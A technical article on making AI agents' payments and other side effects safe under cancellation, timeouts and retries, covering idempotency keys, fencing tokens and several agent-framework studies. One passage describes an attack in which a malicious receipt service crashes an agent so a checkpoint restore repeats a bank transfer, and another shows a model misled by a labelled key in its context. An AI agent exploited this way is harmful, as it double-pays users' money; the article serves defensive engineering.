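Most software stops a running job through cooperative cancellation, which means setting a flag and relying on the job to check it. Killing the job outright could leave a file half written or a database record locked, so the programmer chooses safe points for the job to check the flag and exit.

The Ruby SDK for the Model Context Protocol gives each tool a token to check for cancellation, but never forces the tool to stop. A tool that processes a list can check the token before each item. If a tool makes one call to a payment provider and waits 60 seconds for the result, it can't check the token while it waits.

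*Nexus* measures the difference it makes when a job checks for cancellation. The test job had twelve stages, each of which waited 200 milliseconds and then added a record to a file. The testers cancelled the job after the third record. One version checked for a cancellation before writing each record, and the other was identical but never checked. They ran each version twelve times, six under each of two pricing schemes.

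| | Job that checks | Job that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stages completed | 3 | 12 |
| Records written after the cancellation returned | 0 | 8 or 9 |
| Average time from then until the task ended | 0.6–0.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Final status | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Charge to the caller | None | None |

If the stages had been twelve invoices, the job without the check would have paid all of them, and the platform would have recorded the job as cancelled. The zero charge doesn't show that a job stopped early either, because the platform charges nothing for a cancelled job, whatever it has done. Only the file showed how many stages had run. The job that stopped cleanly at stage three was short, ran locally and had a check before every write, so its result is about the best that cooperative cancellation can do.

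### Work left behind on another thread

A program can also stop waiting for work without stopping the work itself. Many agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) run slow tools on a separate thread so that the rest of the program can continue. When the user cancels, the framework ends the code that was waiting for the tool, but the cancellation doesn't reach the tool's thread, which runs until the tool finishes.

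Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this in six frameworks using small programs without a language model. Each program recorded exactly when its effect occurred. A framework failed if the effect occurred after the caller was notified of the cancellation or a timeout.

| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a thread | Cancelled, asynchronous tool | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Late effect | Clean | Late effect |
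| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | – | Clean |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | Clean | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | Clean | Clean, or refuses the set-up |
| CrewAI | Late effect | – | Caller waits, effect lands |
| LangGraph.js | – | Late effect | Late effect |

A dash means the test didn't apply or Khan didn't run it. In all five Python frameworks, the effect still happened when the tool ran on a thread. An asynchronous Python tool regularly hands control back to the framework, which can interrupt it at those points. All three frameworks that Khan tested with such tools stopped cleanly. JavaScript has no equivalent way to interrupt work in progress, and an asynchronous tool in LangGraph.js finished after the framework had acknowledged the cancellation. Whether "Stop" works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote the tool, which the user can't see.

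The timeout results varied more. In three frameworks, the tool's action still took effect after a timeout was reported. For two of them, the Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework, Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program because neither has a built-in time limit for a run. CrewAI waited past the deadline for the tool to finish before reporting a timeout, so the caller got an error for work that was already complete. The OpenAI kit stops asynchronous tools cleanly and doesn't let developers put its built-in time limit on tools it can't interrupt. This restriction is inconvenient, but it prevents developers from relying on a limit that the kit can't enforce.

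Khan repeated the tests in at least three computing environments and got the same results each time. The tests show that these failures exist and how they arise, but they can't show how often real users encounter them. Khan, who proposes a fix, estimates the damage from each failure at a single effect in progress.

Khan also ran the tests on Temporal, a workflow engine that records each step so that a job can resume after a crash without repeating finished steps. Temporal can deliver a cancellation to a running step only when the step sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running. In the tests, a step that sent no heartbeats took effect even after the caller had seen the cancellation. When the same step sent heartbeats, it stopped and changed nothing. Temporal documents this behaviour.

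### Effects behind a "cancelled" report

Suppressing the reply makes these failures harder to notice. In the Ruby kit, once a tool has noticed a cancellation, the server drops the tool's response, as the MCP rules recommend. Consider a payment tool whose author put the check in the wrong place:

1. At 1 s the tool sends the $480 to the payment provider and waits.
2. At 30 s the agent's software times out and cancels.
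3. At 90 s the provider moves the money and returns a confirmation number.
4. The tool checks its token, finds the cancellation and exits.
5. The server drops the response, and the confirmation number with it.

Every component has worked as instructed, but the agent has received no notice that the supplier has been paid. The tool's author can prevent the worst outcomes by having the tool check the token before paying and, immediately after paying, save the confirmation where a later status check can find it.

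Wrongly reporting that a command was stopped is worse than reporting nothing. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tested his own desktop harness, Crewroom. He started a 30-second command and pressed Ctrl-C to interrupt it after four seconds. In all three runs, the harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its effect. The harness then exited after about 30 seconds with the code for success. In a single run with a three-second timeout, the harness reported that the command had timed out, but the command again finished its work.

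After an ordinary timeout, a careful model has reason to treat the action as possibly completed. The message "Aborted before completion" removes that reason and makes a retry look safe. Oddly, the same harness gave a more accurate report when Joshi killed it at four seconds than when it stopped in an orderly way. The command died with the harness in all three runs, and after the restart the harness told the model that the outcome was unknown and that it should check.

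Joshi tested his own unpublished program in one mode, so the three runs are weak evidence about harnesses in general. Still, he had no obvious reason to make his own product look bad, and Khan's results from much more widely used frameworks support the same conclusion.

### What the reply should contain

A useful reply to a cancellation has to give the state of the effect. The state of the request isn't enough, as the Nexus jobs show. Three answers cover the cases:

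| Answer | Plain retry | Corrected retry |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped: no effect, and none can follow | Send the $480 again | Send the $408 |
| Already done, with a reference number | Report the invoice as paid | Recover the extra $72 |
| Unknown | Send nothing and ask again later | Send nothing and ask again later |

Only a "stopped" result justifies a new payment. It means the attempt has ended and had no effect, which meets both parts of the condition that Liu and colleagues set for a retry without a key. If a batch stopped partway, the provider should list the payments already made so that the agent can send the rest.

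To answer "stopped" truthfully, the provider has to settle the race in one place. A common way is to give each payment a status in the same database that holds the money:

1. The payment starts as "pending".
2. The worker moves the money and changes "pending" to "committed" in a single step that either happens completely or doesn't happen at all.
3. A cancellation changes "pending" to "cancelled".
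4. The database lets only one of these changes succeed, because each requires the status to be "pending" at that moment.

If the cancellation is recorded first, the worker reads the status "cancelled" and can't pay. If the worker commits first, the status is already "committed" when the provider processes the cancellation, so the provider replies that the payment is done. The last check and the commit are a single step, so a cancellation can't take effect between them.

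This works only while the money and the status are in one database. A provider that passes payments on to a bank can cancel a payment reliably only before handing it over. After that, the provider can truthfully answer only "unknown" until the bank reports back.

The cancellation should also name attempt A1, not the whole invoice, or it could stop the replacement along with the original. If the software kit has sent A1 several times, the cancellation has to cover every copy. The reply to a cancellation can get lost, so the agent needs to be able to resend the cancellation. That is safe with the scheme above, because cancelling A1 twice has the same effect as cancelling it once.

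None of the protocols described here has a standard field for these three answers, but a tool's author could still supply them. The status message of an MCP task, for example, could state that no payment went out. But the model would then be reading free text, and the author would have to make sure it was true.

### Where cancellation still helps

Cancellation works best when a job is long and has many small steps, or when it spends a long time waiting. In the Nexus test, the jobs that checked for cancellation avoided nine of their twelve stages. In the invoice example, attempt 1 sits in a queue for 50 seconds after the agent gives up, so a provider that checks its queue for cancellations would have plenty of time to remove it. Cancelling also frees memory and connections on an overloaded server, and can remove an approval prompt before someone clicks it by mistake.

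Cancellation is particularly valuable for the corrected retry. Checking can show the agent whether the wrong $480 has gone out, but only a cancellation gives it a chance to stop the payment. The agent should cancel attempt 1, wait for an answer, and send the $408 only if the answer is "stopped". Sending the cancellation and the new payment together would save a few seconds but risk paying $888 in total.

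A provider that only acknowledges cancellations never tells the agent whether the old payment was stopped. The agent should still cancel, since this may prevent the old payment and takes almost no effort, but cancelling doesn't make it safer to send a new one. If the agent is only retrying the same payment, it can avoid the wait when the provider can recognise both attempts as one payment.

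## Idempotency keys: letting several attempts have one effect

An idempotency key is a value that the caller sends with every attempt at one operation. Unlike an attempt identifier, which is new each time, the key stays the same. The provider records each key it receives, and if a later request has the same key, the provider returns the earlier result without acting again. The name comes from mathematics, where an operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

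Mark Nottingham proposed something similar for the web in 2005, under the name "POST Once Exactly". A more recent proposal from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, would put the key in a standard web request header called Idempotency-Key. The workflow software company Hatchet reports that this proposal credits both Nottingham and the payment company Stripe. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still cited the proposal as a draft in March 2026. Meanwhile, each provider sets its own rules.

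### What the provider does with a key

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes what a customer sees when sending a key. A provider can produce that behaviour with these steps:

1. The provider checks the caller's credentials and the form of the request. If either is wrong, it returns an error and saves nothing, so the caller can fix the mistake and use the key again.
2. It claims the key by adding a row to a table, with the key, the request's parameters and the status "in progress". The database refuses a second row with the same key.
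3. If the row was new, the provider makes the payment, saves its response in the row and changes the status to "finished".
4. If the row already existed, the provider compares the new parameters with the saved ones and returns an error if they differ.
5. If they match and the status is "in progress", the provider replies that the first request is still running.
6. If they match and the status is "finished", the provider sends the saved response again.

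In the plain retry, the agent gives both attempts at the $480 invoice the same key, K1, and the supplier receives $480 once, whichever attempt makes the payment. If the provider claims K1 when it accepts attempt 1, at 1 s, attempt 2 gets the reply in step 5 because attempt 1 is still in progress. The agent waits, asks again with K1 after 90 s, and receives the confirmation. If the provider claims keys only when a worker takes the job from the queue, attempt 2 claims K1 first and pays at 32 s. The worker reaches attempt 1 at 80 s, finds K1 finished and skips the payment.

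According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, the service returns the original response to a retry even if the system's state has since changed. If a bookkeeper has refunded the $480 in the meantime, a retry with K1 still returns the original success response. Stripe adds a header to replayed responses, which a harness could use to warn the model that the result is old.

### Two attempts at the same moment

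A server has to claim the key in a single action. When two copies of a request reach two servers a few milliseconds apart, the database in step 2 accepts one row and refuses the other, so only one server makes the payment. If the servers instead checked for the key and then added it as a separate action, both could find it missing and both make the payment.

The AWS Compute Blog describes this mistake in small programs that save the key after doing the work. Two copies of an event can then each run as if they were the first. The blog recommends inserting a lock as soon as the event arrives.

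The server that loses the race still has to answer its caller. Stripe returns error 409 ("conflict"). When the error occurs because the first request is still running, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells callers to wait and retry with the same key and parameters. A model may respond to "conflict" by using a new key, which can start a second payment.

### A crash between the payment and the record

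Keys also have to work when the server crashes partway through a payment. If the provider moves the money at 90 s and its server crashes before saving the response, the outcome depends on when it claimed K1. If it saves keys only at the end, it has no record of K1 and the next attempt pays again. If it claimed K1 at the start, the key is still marked "in progress" after a restart, but the provider can't tell from its table whether the money moved, just as the agent couldn't tell after the timeout. Releasing the key risks a second payment, and keeping it locked may leave the supplier unpaid.

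A provider can avoid this by saving the effect and the record together. If the money and the keys are in one database, a single transaction can change the balance and mark K1 as finished, so a crash leaves either both changes or neither. *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) describes RIFL, a mechanism that does this in a storage system. Each request carries a client number and a sequence number. The server saves those numbers and the result in a completion record, in the same indivisible step as the change to the data. If the data later moves to another server, the completion record moves with it, so a retry there still finds the old result.

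A payment provider usually has to ask a bank to move the money, and no single transaction covers both companies' databases. If the bank accepts idempotency keys, the provider can send its own key with the request and safely repeat the request after a crash. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* gives two ways to handle a retry when the first try failed partway. If the database undid the first try completely, the server can run the whole request again. Otherwise it recovers the saved state and continues from there.

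Some failures still leave the outcome unclear. Stripe's older interface, API v1, saves a server error (code 500) like any other response, so every retry with K1 returns the same error, even if the money moved. Stripe tries to repair such operations later and notifies the customer's software of anything it creates, but the repair may not succeed, and the saved response never changes. Stripe advises callers to treat the outcome as unknown, look up the payment, and avoid new keys until they know what happened.

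Under the newer API v2, a retry with the same key makes Stripe try to finish the failed work and return an updated response. This suits an agent that retries until it sees a success. With v1, the same agent would keep receiving the old error until Stripe deleted the key, and its next retry would start a new payment.

### When the provider forgets the key

Once a provider deletes a key, it treats a request that reuses that key as new. Providers differ widely in how long they keep keys. Adyen, another payment company, keeps them for at least a week, while Amazon Pay stores them indefinitely. According to Nuvei's *Idempotency support*, a key lasts 15 minutes, and a later request with the same key counts as a new operation.

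| Provider | How long a key lasts | Where the provider checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuvei | 15 minutes | – |
| Stripe API v1 | At least 24 hours | Within one account |
| Adyen | At least 7 days | Within one company account and region |
| Stripe API v2 | 30 days | – |
| Amazon Pay | Indefinitely | Within one merchant account |

An agent that waits 20 minutes for a person's approval can no longer rely on its idempotency key at Nuvei, but at Stripe it has a day. Stripe tells callers who still have no result after 24 hours not to retry with either the old key or a new one. They should look up the payment instead, and contact support if the outcome is still unclear.

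A stale attempt can also arrive after its key has expired. Suppose attempt 2 pays with K1 at 32 s, the provider keeps keys for 15 minutes, and attempt 1 spends 20 minutes in a queue before the key check. K1 has expired by the time attempt 1 reaches the check, so the provider pays again. The provider therefore has to keep keys for longer than the longest delay, just as a waiting agent has to wait longer than that delay. But keeping a key for a month takes only a little storage, while an agent that waits a month leaves the supplier unpaid.

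RIFL handles deletion better than a fixed time limit does. The client tells the server which results it has received, and the server deletes those records. Because the sequence numbers only rise, the server can recognise a late copy of a finished request by its low number and refuse it, even after deleting the record. Random keys have no order, so a provider that has deleted one can't recognise it as old. RIFL's numbers have the same limitation as Birrell and Nelson's, because a program that gives up and makes a new call gets a new number.

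Keys also work only within their scope. According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, "zonal" requests to EC2, which rents out virtual servers, complete at most once in each Availability Zone, a separate group of data centres within a region. The same key sent to two zones launches servers in both. Adyen doesn't check for duplicates across regions. Software often switches to another region after a timeout, which is a sensible way to survive an outage, but with these providers the first region's keys give no protection in the second.

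### One action for all five states

Without an idempotency key, neither paying again nor stopping is right in all five states of attempt 1. Li's Proposition 2 gives conditions under which resending with the same key is right in all of them. The service must execute the operation at most once per key, return the original outcome for repeats, and resume a partly completed batch where it stopped. The agent can then resend with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement, and the operation will have exactly one effect.

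| State of attempt 1 | What happens when the agent resends with K1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The provider pays | One payment |
| Committed | The provider returns the first confirmation | One payment |
| Late | One attempt pays, and the other has no effect | One payment |
| Partial | The provider pays the rest of the batch | One payment per invoice |
| Duplicated | The provider returns the first confirmation, and the extra copy has no effect | One payment |

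Every execution carries the same key, including the late original and any copy the network made, so at most one can have an effect. The agent resends until it gets an acknowledgement, so at least one does.

Li's limit on checking applies to writes without key support, where the agent has to work out the state of attempt 1 before acting. With a key, the agent can act without finding out whether attempt 1 was lost or late, because the provider compares the two requests when the second one reaches the key check. By then, the provider has a record of the first.

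These conditions are hard to meet, though: the provider must still have the key when the last copy arrives, and the agent must eventually receive an acknowledgement. When Stripe's API v1 saves a 500 error, it meets the first condition and prevents a second payment, but an agent that keeps resending may never receive a success message.

### LIMBO with keys on every write

In LIMBO's usual setting, only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accept a key. Li also ran a version in which all of them do, with the new parameter described in each tool's documentation and nothing else changed. Across four models, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In a third version, a guard (software around the tool) also attached keys automatically. The table gives the duplicate rate for each kind of fault:

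| Fault | Few writes accept keys | All writes accept keys | All accept keys, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The models attached a key in 98% of episodes with a fault, without being told to. The guard alone was much less effective. When few writes accepted keys, it removed the duplicates after lost replies, misleading errors and partial batches, but late commits still produced duplicates in 68% of episodes.

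Li also examined each resend after a late request in the versions with keys on every write:

| What the agent did | Resends | Share that produced a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Reused the original key | 432 | 0% |
| Had sent the first request without a key | 56 | 68% |
| Made a new key for the retry | 2 | 100% |

In the middle row, adding a key to the retry came too late because the queued request had none. In the last row, the agent changed the key, for example by appending "-retry1". That would be good practice for an attempt identifier, but an idempotency key works only if it stays the same across retries.

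The zero in the first row is partly due to Li's simulator, which enforces keys perfectly and never loses one. A real provider might do worse if its key table had a race or a crash. The agents reused the original key in 432 of 490 resends (88%), though some of those runs had the guard's help. Li proposes that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

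### Requests that the network delivers twice

A messaging system that guarantees delivery usually resends a message when it gets no confirmation, so the provider can receive one request twice. This fault, called redelivery, produces the duplicated state, but the agent receives only an ordinary success message.

Without keys on every write, five of the six strongest models duplicated the action in 74% of redelivery episodes, and the sixth did so in 75%. These rates suggest that a model's skill doesn't affect how often it duplicates an action. In the remaining quarter of episodes, the writes were presumably already safe to repeat or accepted a key.

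Li also tested a program that could detect every request in transit and hold back any repeat. Duplicates still occurred in 105 episodes, and 95% of those came from redelivery on writes without key support. No software on the agent's side can prevent these duplicates, because the second copy is created after the request has left the agent.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate effects only if the agent sends it with the first request. An agent that adds keys only after an error is therefore not protected against redelivery or its own late requests.

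### How agents lose their keys

The provider's SDK often creates the key. Stripe's SDKs can generate a key and reuse it for their own automatic retries, but Stripe tells developers to create and save the key themselves if their programs retry in a separate call or after a restart. An agent's retry is usually a separate call. In the earlier example, with three attempts at each of three layers, the SDK would put one key on each group of three requests, so the 27 requests would carry nine keys and the supplier could receive up to nine payments.

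Models also tend to reword requests when they retry. A model might describe a payment as "Invoice 1042" on the first attempt and "Payment for invoice 1042" on the second. If the key stays the same, a provider that compares parameters rejects the second request, which is safe, but the agent then has to interpret the error. If the harness computes the key from the request's contents, the new wording produces a new key and the supplier is paid twice. The harness can avoid both outcomes by saving the entire first request and resending it unchanged.

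A third way to lose a key is to restore a state saved before the key was created. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that can be restored after a crash. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent transfers $500 to Bob under a random reference number. It then calls a receipt service that Bob controls, and the service sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer, the agent repeats the transfer under a new reference number, and the bank processes it as a new transaction. Bob receives $1,000 in total, and he can repeat the attack.

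Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten trials without a restore did. These results show that the restore caused the duplicates, but ten trials with one model and a deliberately placed checkpoint can't show how often this happens in practice.

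Zheng and colleagues attribute the problem to language models, which can produce different text from the same input because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. That explains the reworded requests but not the reference number, since an ordinary program that draws a random number after a checkpoint will also draw a new one after a restore. Both problems can be fixed by creating the key before the checkpoint or saving it somewhere the restore doesn't touch. AWS similarly advises users of its kit for long-running programs to generate the key once inside a saved step, because code outside the step runs again and produces a different key.

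Zheng and colleagues' proposed fix, also called ACRFence, records every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a second language model compares the new call with the record, ignoring fields such as reference numbers and timestamps. If the calls mean the same thing, the agent gets the recorded response. If the recipient or amount differs, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. This would at least prevent a corrected amount from going out unnoticed. But Zheng and colleagues haven't implemented the design, and the second model could misjudge a call. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) goes further by measuring how five frameworks behave after a restore and supplying a working repair for the code that saves their checkpoints.

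### Computing a key from the request

Software that can't save a key may try to recompute it. Mansoor and colleagues use this formula in their wrapper:

k = hash(agent ID, action type, payload, time bucket)

A hash function turns its inputs into a short string that is always the same for the same inputs and changes if any input changes. The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the current time rounded down, for example to the minute. The wrapper computes the key once and passes it to both attempts, so its own retry is safe. Problems arise when the key is computed again because the model has called the tool a second time or the harness has restarted.

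With one-minute buckets, attempts at 12:00:10 and 12:00:40 get the same key. Attempts at 12:00:40 and 12:01:10 are also 30 seconds apart, but they fall in different minutes and get different keys, so the supplier receives $960. If the first attempt is equally likely to start at any moment, a retry g seconds later falls in a different B-second bucket with probability g/B, or with certainty if g is at least B. For a 30-second gap and one-minute buckets, the probability is 30/60, or 50%.

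Longer buckets cause the opposite error. A supplier might send two invoices for $480, and the payload might give the supplier and the amount but not the invoice number. If the agent pays both within one bucket, the requests have the same key, and the provider answers the second request with the confirmation of the first. The agent reports both invoices as paid, but the supplier has received only one payment. For payments h seconds apart, the probability that both fall in the same bucket is 1 − h/B, or zero if h is at least B.

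| Bucket | Retry after 30 s gets a new key (one payment wanted, two made) | Payments 10 minutes apart share a key (two wanted, one made) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 83% |
| 1 day | 0.03% | 99% |

You can't tell from the time between two requests whether the user wants one payment or two. The five-minute bucket looks like a fair compromise here only because the two invoices are ten minutes apart. An agent working through a pile of invoices might pay them seconds apart, and a job that resumes after a crash might retry a payment an hour later.

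In an article on idempotent interfaces, AWS engineer Malcolm Featonby notes that a customer who sends two identical requests for a rented server may want two identical servers (the passage is reproduced on Hypothesis, a web annotation service). Amazon therefore prefers to have the caller supply an identifier that makes the intention explicit.

The other inputs to the formula also cause problems. The agent ID changes if a second agent takes over the job, and the payload changes if the model rewords a description. Either change produces a new key for the same operation. Mansoor and colleagues' invoice task includes an invoice number, which would keep two invoices apart, but the number is only part of the payload, so rewording another part would still change the key.

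Tying the key to the operation, as in "invoice 1042, payment 1", is safer. Stripe similarly suggests using a shopping cart's ID. The key includes a payment number because a provider may save a refusal under the key and return it to every retry. The software should use "payment 2" only once it knows that the first payment has ended without moving any money. Adyen instead recommends random keys, so that one user of a shared account can't guess another's key and read the response. Software can meet both needs by generating a random key once and storing it under the operation identifier before sending the first request.

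### A wrong key in the prompt

Sometimes the model has to pick the key. The rule from Liu and colleagues has a condition for retries without a key and a second way to justify a retry, called ProtectedReplay. ProtectedReplay requires the chosen key to carry an enforced guarantee for the same operation with the same contents, within the key's scope and lifetime. A retry with K1 meets this requirement in the plain case, even if the agent knows nothing about attempt 1. A retry with an expired key doesn't, and neither does one with K1 and a different amount.

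Liu and colleagues tested whether models apply the rule when they have all the information. The prompt described a call that had timed out and a lookup that had found nothing but might be out of date. It also explained that the provider merges requests with the same key and keeps keys for 24 hours, and it gave the original key. The right decision was to retry with that key. Some prompts contained one more line, with a second key that gave no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions for each version:

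| Description of the second key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the second key | Didn't retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose the original key every time. In a test of three more wordings of each kind, Luna used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the text called the second key some kind of recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the text used a neutral phrase. When the second key was labelled "unrelated", Luna never used the wrong key, but in almost half of its decisions it did not make a retry that would have been safe.

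The study tested only one model, with reasoning switched off, on four software tasks, and the label "recovery key" nearly tells the model to use that key. The simulated provider also never deleted a key, so the study doesn't test expiry. Still, an agent's context can easily contain keys from other operations, in an old tool log or an example, and a label there could mislead a model in the same way. If the harness attaches the saved key itself, the model doesn't choose which key to use.

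### Why a key can't put the correction first

In the corrected retry, the agent has sent $480 under K1 and now wants to send $408. It can use K1 again or make a new key, K2:

| Key on the $408 request | Situation at the provider | What the supplier receives |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Attempt 1 has claimed K1, and the provider compares parameters | $480, and the agent gets an error |
| K1 | Attempt 1 has claimed K1, and the provider doesn't compare parameters | $480, and the agent gets the old confirmation |
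| K1 | Attempt 1 hasn't reached the key check yet | $408, and attempt 1 fails when it arrives |
| K2 | Attempt 1 is still on its way or has already paid | $888 |

Most of the payment providers above return an error for changed parameters, which is useful because the agent can learn from it that another request already holds the key. Returning the old confirmation is more dangerous, since the agent may read it as proof that the $408 went through. In AWS's zonal requests for virtual servers, a retry with different parameters may either fail with a mismatch error or return successfully without doing anything.

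In the third row, the corrected amount takes effect only because its request happened to claim K1 first. The agent can't control or see the order in which the requests reach the key check.

When parameters have changed, Stripe advises confirming that the original operation didn't succeed and isn't still running before sending the corrected request with a new key. A retry without any key has to meet the same condition, so the agent again depends on a reliable status check or a cancellation that reports "stopped". K1 can't replace that step, because a provider can tell whether two keys are equal but not which of two requests the user wanted last.

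## Fencing tokens: making the older attempt lose

Numbers, unlike idempotency keys, have an order. If the $480 request carries the number 33 and the $408 request carries 34, a provider that has recorded 34 can refuse anything marked 33, however late it arrives. Engineers call a number used this way a fencing token. The idea comes from work on how machines can take turns using a shared resource, such as a file.

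### Leases and the paused holder

Machines usually take turns changing a file by using a lock, which one machine holds while the others wait. If the holder crashes, it never releases the lock, and the others wait forever. A lease is a lock that expires after a set time unless the holder renews it, so the others can continue after a crash.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) uses leases to let workstations keep local copies of files. A workstation that fetches a program with a 10-second lease can run its copy again five seconds later without asking the file server. Installing a new version has to wait until each leaseholder agrees or its lease runs out, so a crashed workstation can delay the new version by at most 10 seconds. For a file that only one workstation used, 10-second leases cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of the level without leases.

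The server and the holder must agree on when the 10 seconds end. The holder receives the lease slightly after the server grants it, and the two clocks may run at different speeds. Gray and Cheriton therefore have the holder use a shorter term:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the lease term at the server, m_prop is the time a message takes to travel, m_proc is the time each end takes to process it, and ε is an allowance for clock error. If travel and processing take 0.1 s in total and the allowance is 0.4 s, the holder should stop relying on a 10-second lease after 9.5 s.

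This margin works only if the holder acts immediately after checking its clock. Suppose worker A, one of two programs that can pay invoices, has a lease on invoice 1042 until 60 s. At 59 s it checks that the lease is valid, then freezes for 31 seconds. Worker B takes over the lease at 60 s and pays the invoice. When A resumes at 90 s, its next instruction is to send the payment, so the invoice is paid twice.

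Programs do freeze for this long. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, notes that garbage collection, which stops a program to free unused memory, has sometimes lasted several minutes. The database HBase once had this bug. Checking the lease again just before writing doesn't fix it, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. Even if a program never freezes, the network can delay a request that was sent on time. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

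Hazelcast's *FencedLock* documentation states that on a network with no maximum delay, no lock service can guarantee that only one client at a time will act as if it holds the lock, because a slow client looks the same as a crashed one. After attempt 1 timed out, the agent likewise couldn't tell whether that attempt was slow or had crashed.

### A number on every request

Google built a lock service called Chubby for its own data centres. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a process that holds a lock, sends a request and then fails. A second process acquires the lock and does some work before the first process's request arrives. The server may then carry out the old request, although the lock no longer protects it.

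To prevent this, a Chubby client can ask for a sequencer, a short string that contains the lock's name, the mode in which the client holds it, and a generation number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. The client attaches the sequencer to its requests. The receiving server should reject any request whose sequencer is out of date, which it can check against its own copy of Chubby's data or the newest sequencer it has seen. Burrows also describes a simpler version, in which the client sends only a count of how many times the lock has been acquired and the programmer adds one if-statement to the file server.

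Kleppmann popularised the term "fencing token" for this number. With times added to match the example above, his scenario looks like this:

| Time | Worker A, token 33 | Worker B, token 34 | Highest token at the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Gets the lease and token 33 | | None |
| 59 s | Checks its lease, then freezes | | None |
| 60 s | Its lease expires | Gets the lease and token 34 | None |
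| 62 s | Still frozen | Writes, and the resource accepts | 34 |
| 90 s | Resumes and writes, and the resource refuses | | 34 |

Worker A does not need to detect that its lease has expired. The resource does not need a clock either, so an hour-long freeze would have the same result.

In a comment on Kleppmann's post, a reader asked whether a random value would work as well. Kleppmann replied that a storage server receiving a random value for the first time can't determine whether it came from the newest lock holder or from one that got the lock long ago and froze before sending its first request. The server should accept the request in the first case and refuse it in the second.

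For servers that can't check sequencers, Chubby has a cruder safeguard called a lock-delay. If a lock's holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby keeps the lock unavailable for a period that the client chooses, up to one minute, to give old requests time to arrive. Burrows calls this imperfect. In the invoice example, the agent gives up at 30 s, and a one-minute lock-delay from then would end at 90 s, just as attempt 1 commits. If attempt 1 took a second longer, it would commit after the lock-delay had ended. Because a lock-delay only waits for old requests to arrive, it works only if their delay has a known maximum.

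### Checking and writing in one step

The resource's rule is short. Let H be the highest token it has recorded for this invoice. When a request arrives at the point of commit, the resource does the following:

1. It reads H.
2. If the request's token is lower than H, it refuses the request.
3. Otherwise it sets H to the request's token and makes the payment.

No other request for the same invoice may run between these steps. Suppose that H is 33 and two of the provider's servers handle the two attempts at almost the same moment:

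- At 31.9 s, one server reads H for attempt 1, finds 33, and lets the request continue.
- At 32.0 s, another server reads H for attempt 2, sets it to 34 and pays $408.
- At 32.1 s, the first server carries on from where it was and pays $480.

Both checks were correct when the servers made them, yet the supplier has $888. A database can prevent this with a transaction that locks the row containing H until the payment is complete. As with idempotency keys, that works only if H and the money are in the same database.

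The provider also has to check the token when it commits the payment. In the invoice example, it accepts attempt 1 at 1 s, before token 34 exists. If it checks the token only then, attempt 1 passes and enters the queue, and the worker moves the money at 90 s without checking the token again.

Equal tokens pass this check because a worker may need to write many times under one lease, so a fencing token doesn't catch repeats. If the agent sends the $408 payment twice with token 34, the supplier receives $816. The agent also needs an idempotency key to prevent the duplicate payment.

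### The Redlock dispute

Kleppmann wrote his post to criticise Redlock, a lock that runs on Redis, an in-memory data store. A Redlock client requests the lock from several Redis servers, typically five, and holds it if a majority grant it. Kleppmann objected that Redlock produces no number that rises with each grant, so a resource has nothing to check. He also objected that it depends on clocks. In one of his examples, client 1 gets the lock from servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, and C drops the lock early. Client 2 gets the lock from C, D and E, so both clients now have a majority of three out of five.

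Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock and writes under the name antirez (2016), replied the next day. He accepted that Redis should use a clock that never jumps. But he pointed out that a Redlock client checks the time again after collecting the votes, so it accounts for slow votes. Kleppmann admitted that he had overlooked this check, but added that it doesn't help if the delay comes later, on the way to the resource. Sanfilippo didn't dispute that such delays happen, but answered that every lock with an expiry time has the same weakness.

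His main argument about the tokens is that people use distributed locks exactly when they have no other control over the resource. A database that can refuse old tokens can already handle two clients writing at once, so it hardly needs a strong lock. Many locks also protect something that can't check a token, such as another company's interface or a physical object that a machine is moving.

He has a point about outside providers. A payment service with no field for a token can't refuse an old one, which limits everything in this section. But that doesn't make the lock safe. If the provider can't check tokens, worker A still pays at 90 s, so the lock makes double payments rarer without ruling them out. Kleppmann thinks locks are fine for reducing duplicate work, such as running the same computation twice, but he would use a single Redis server instead of five.

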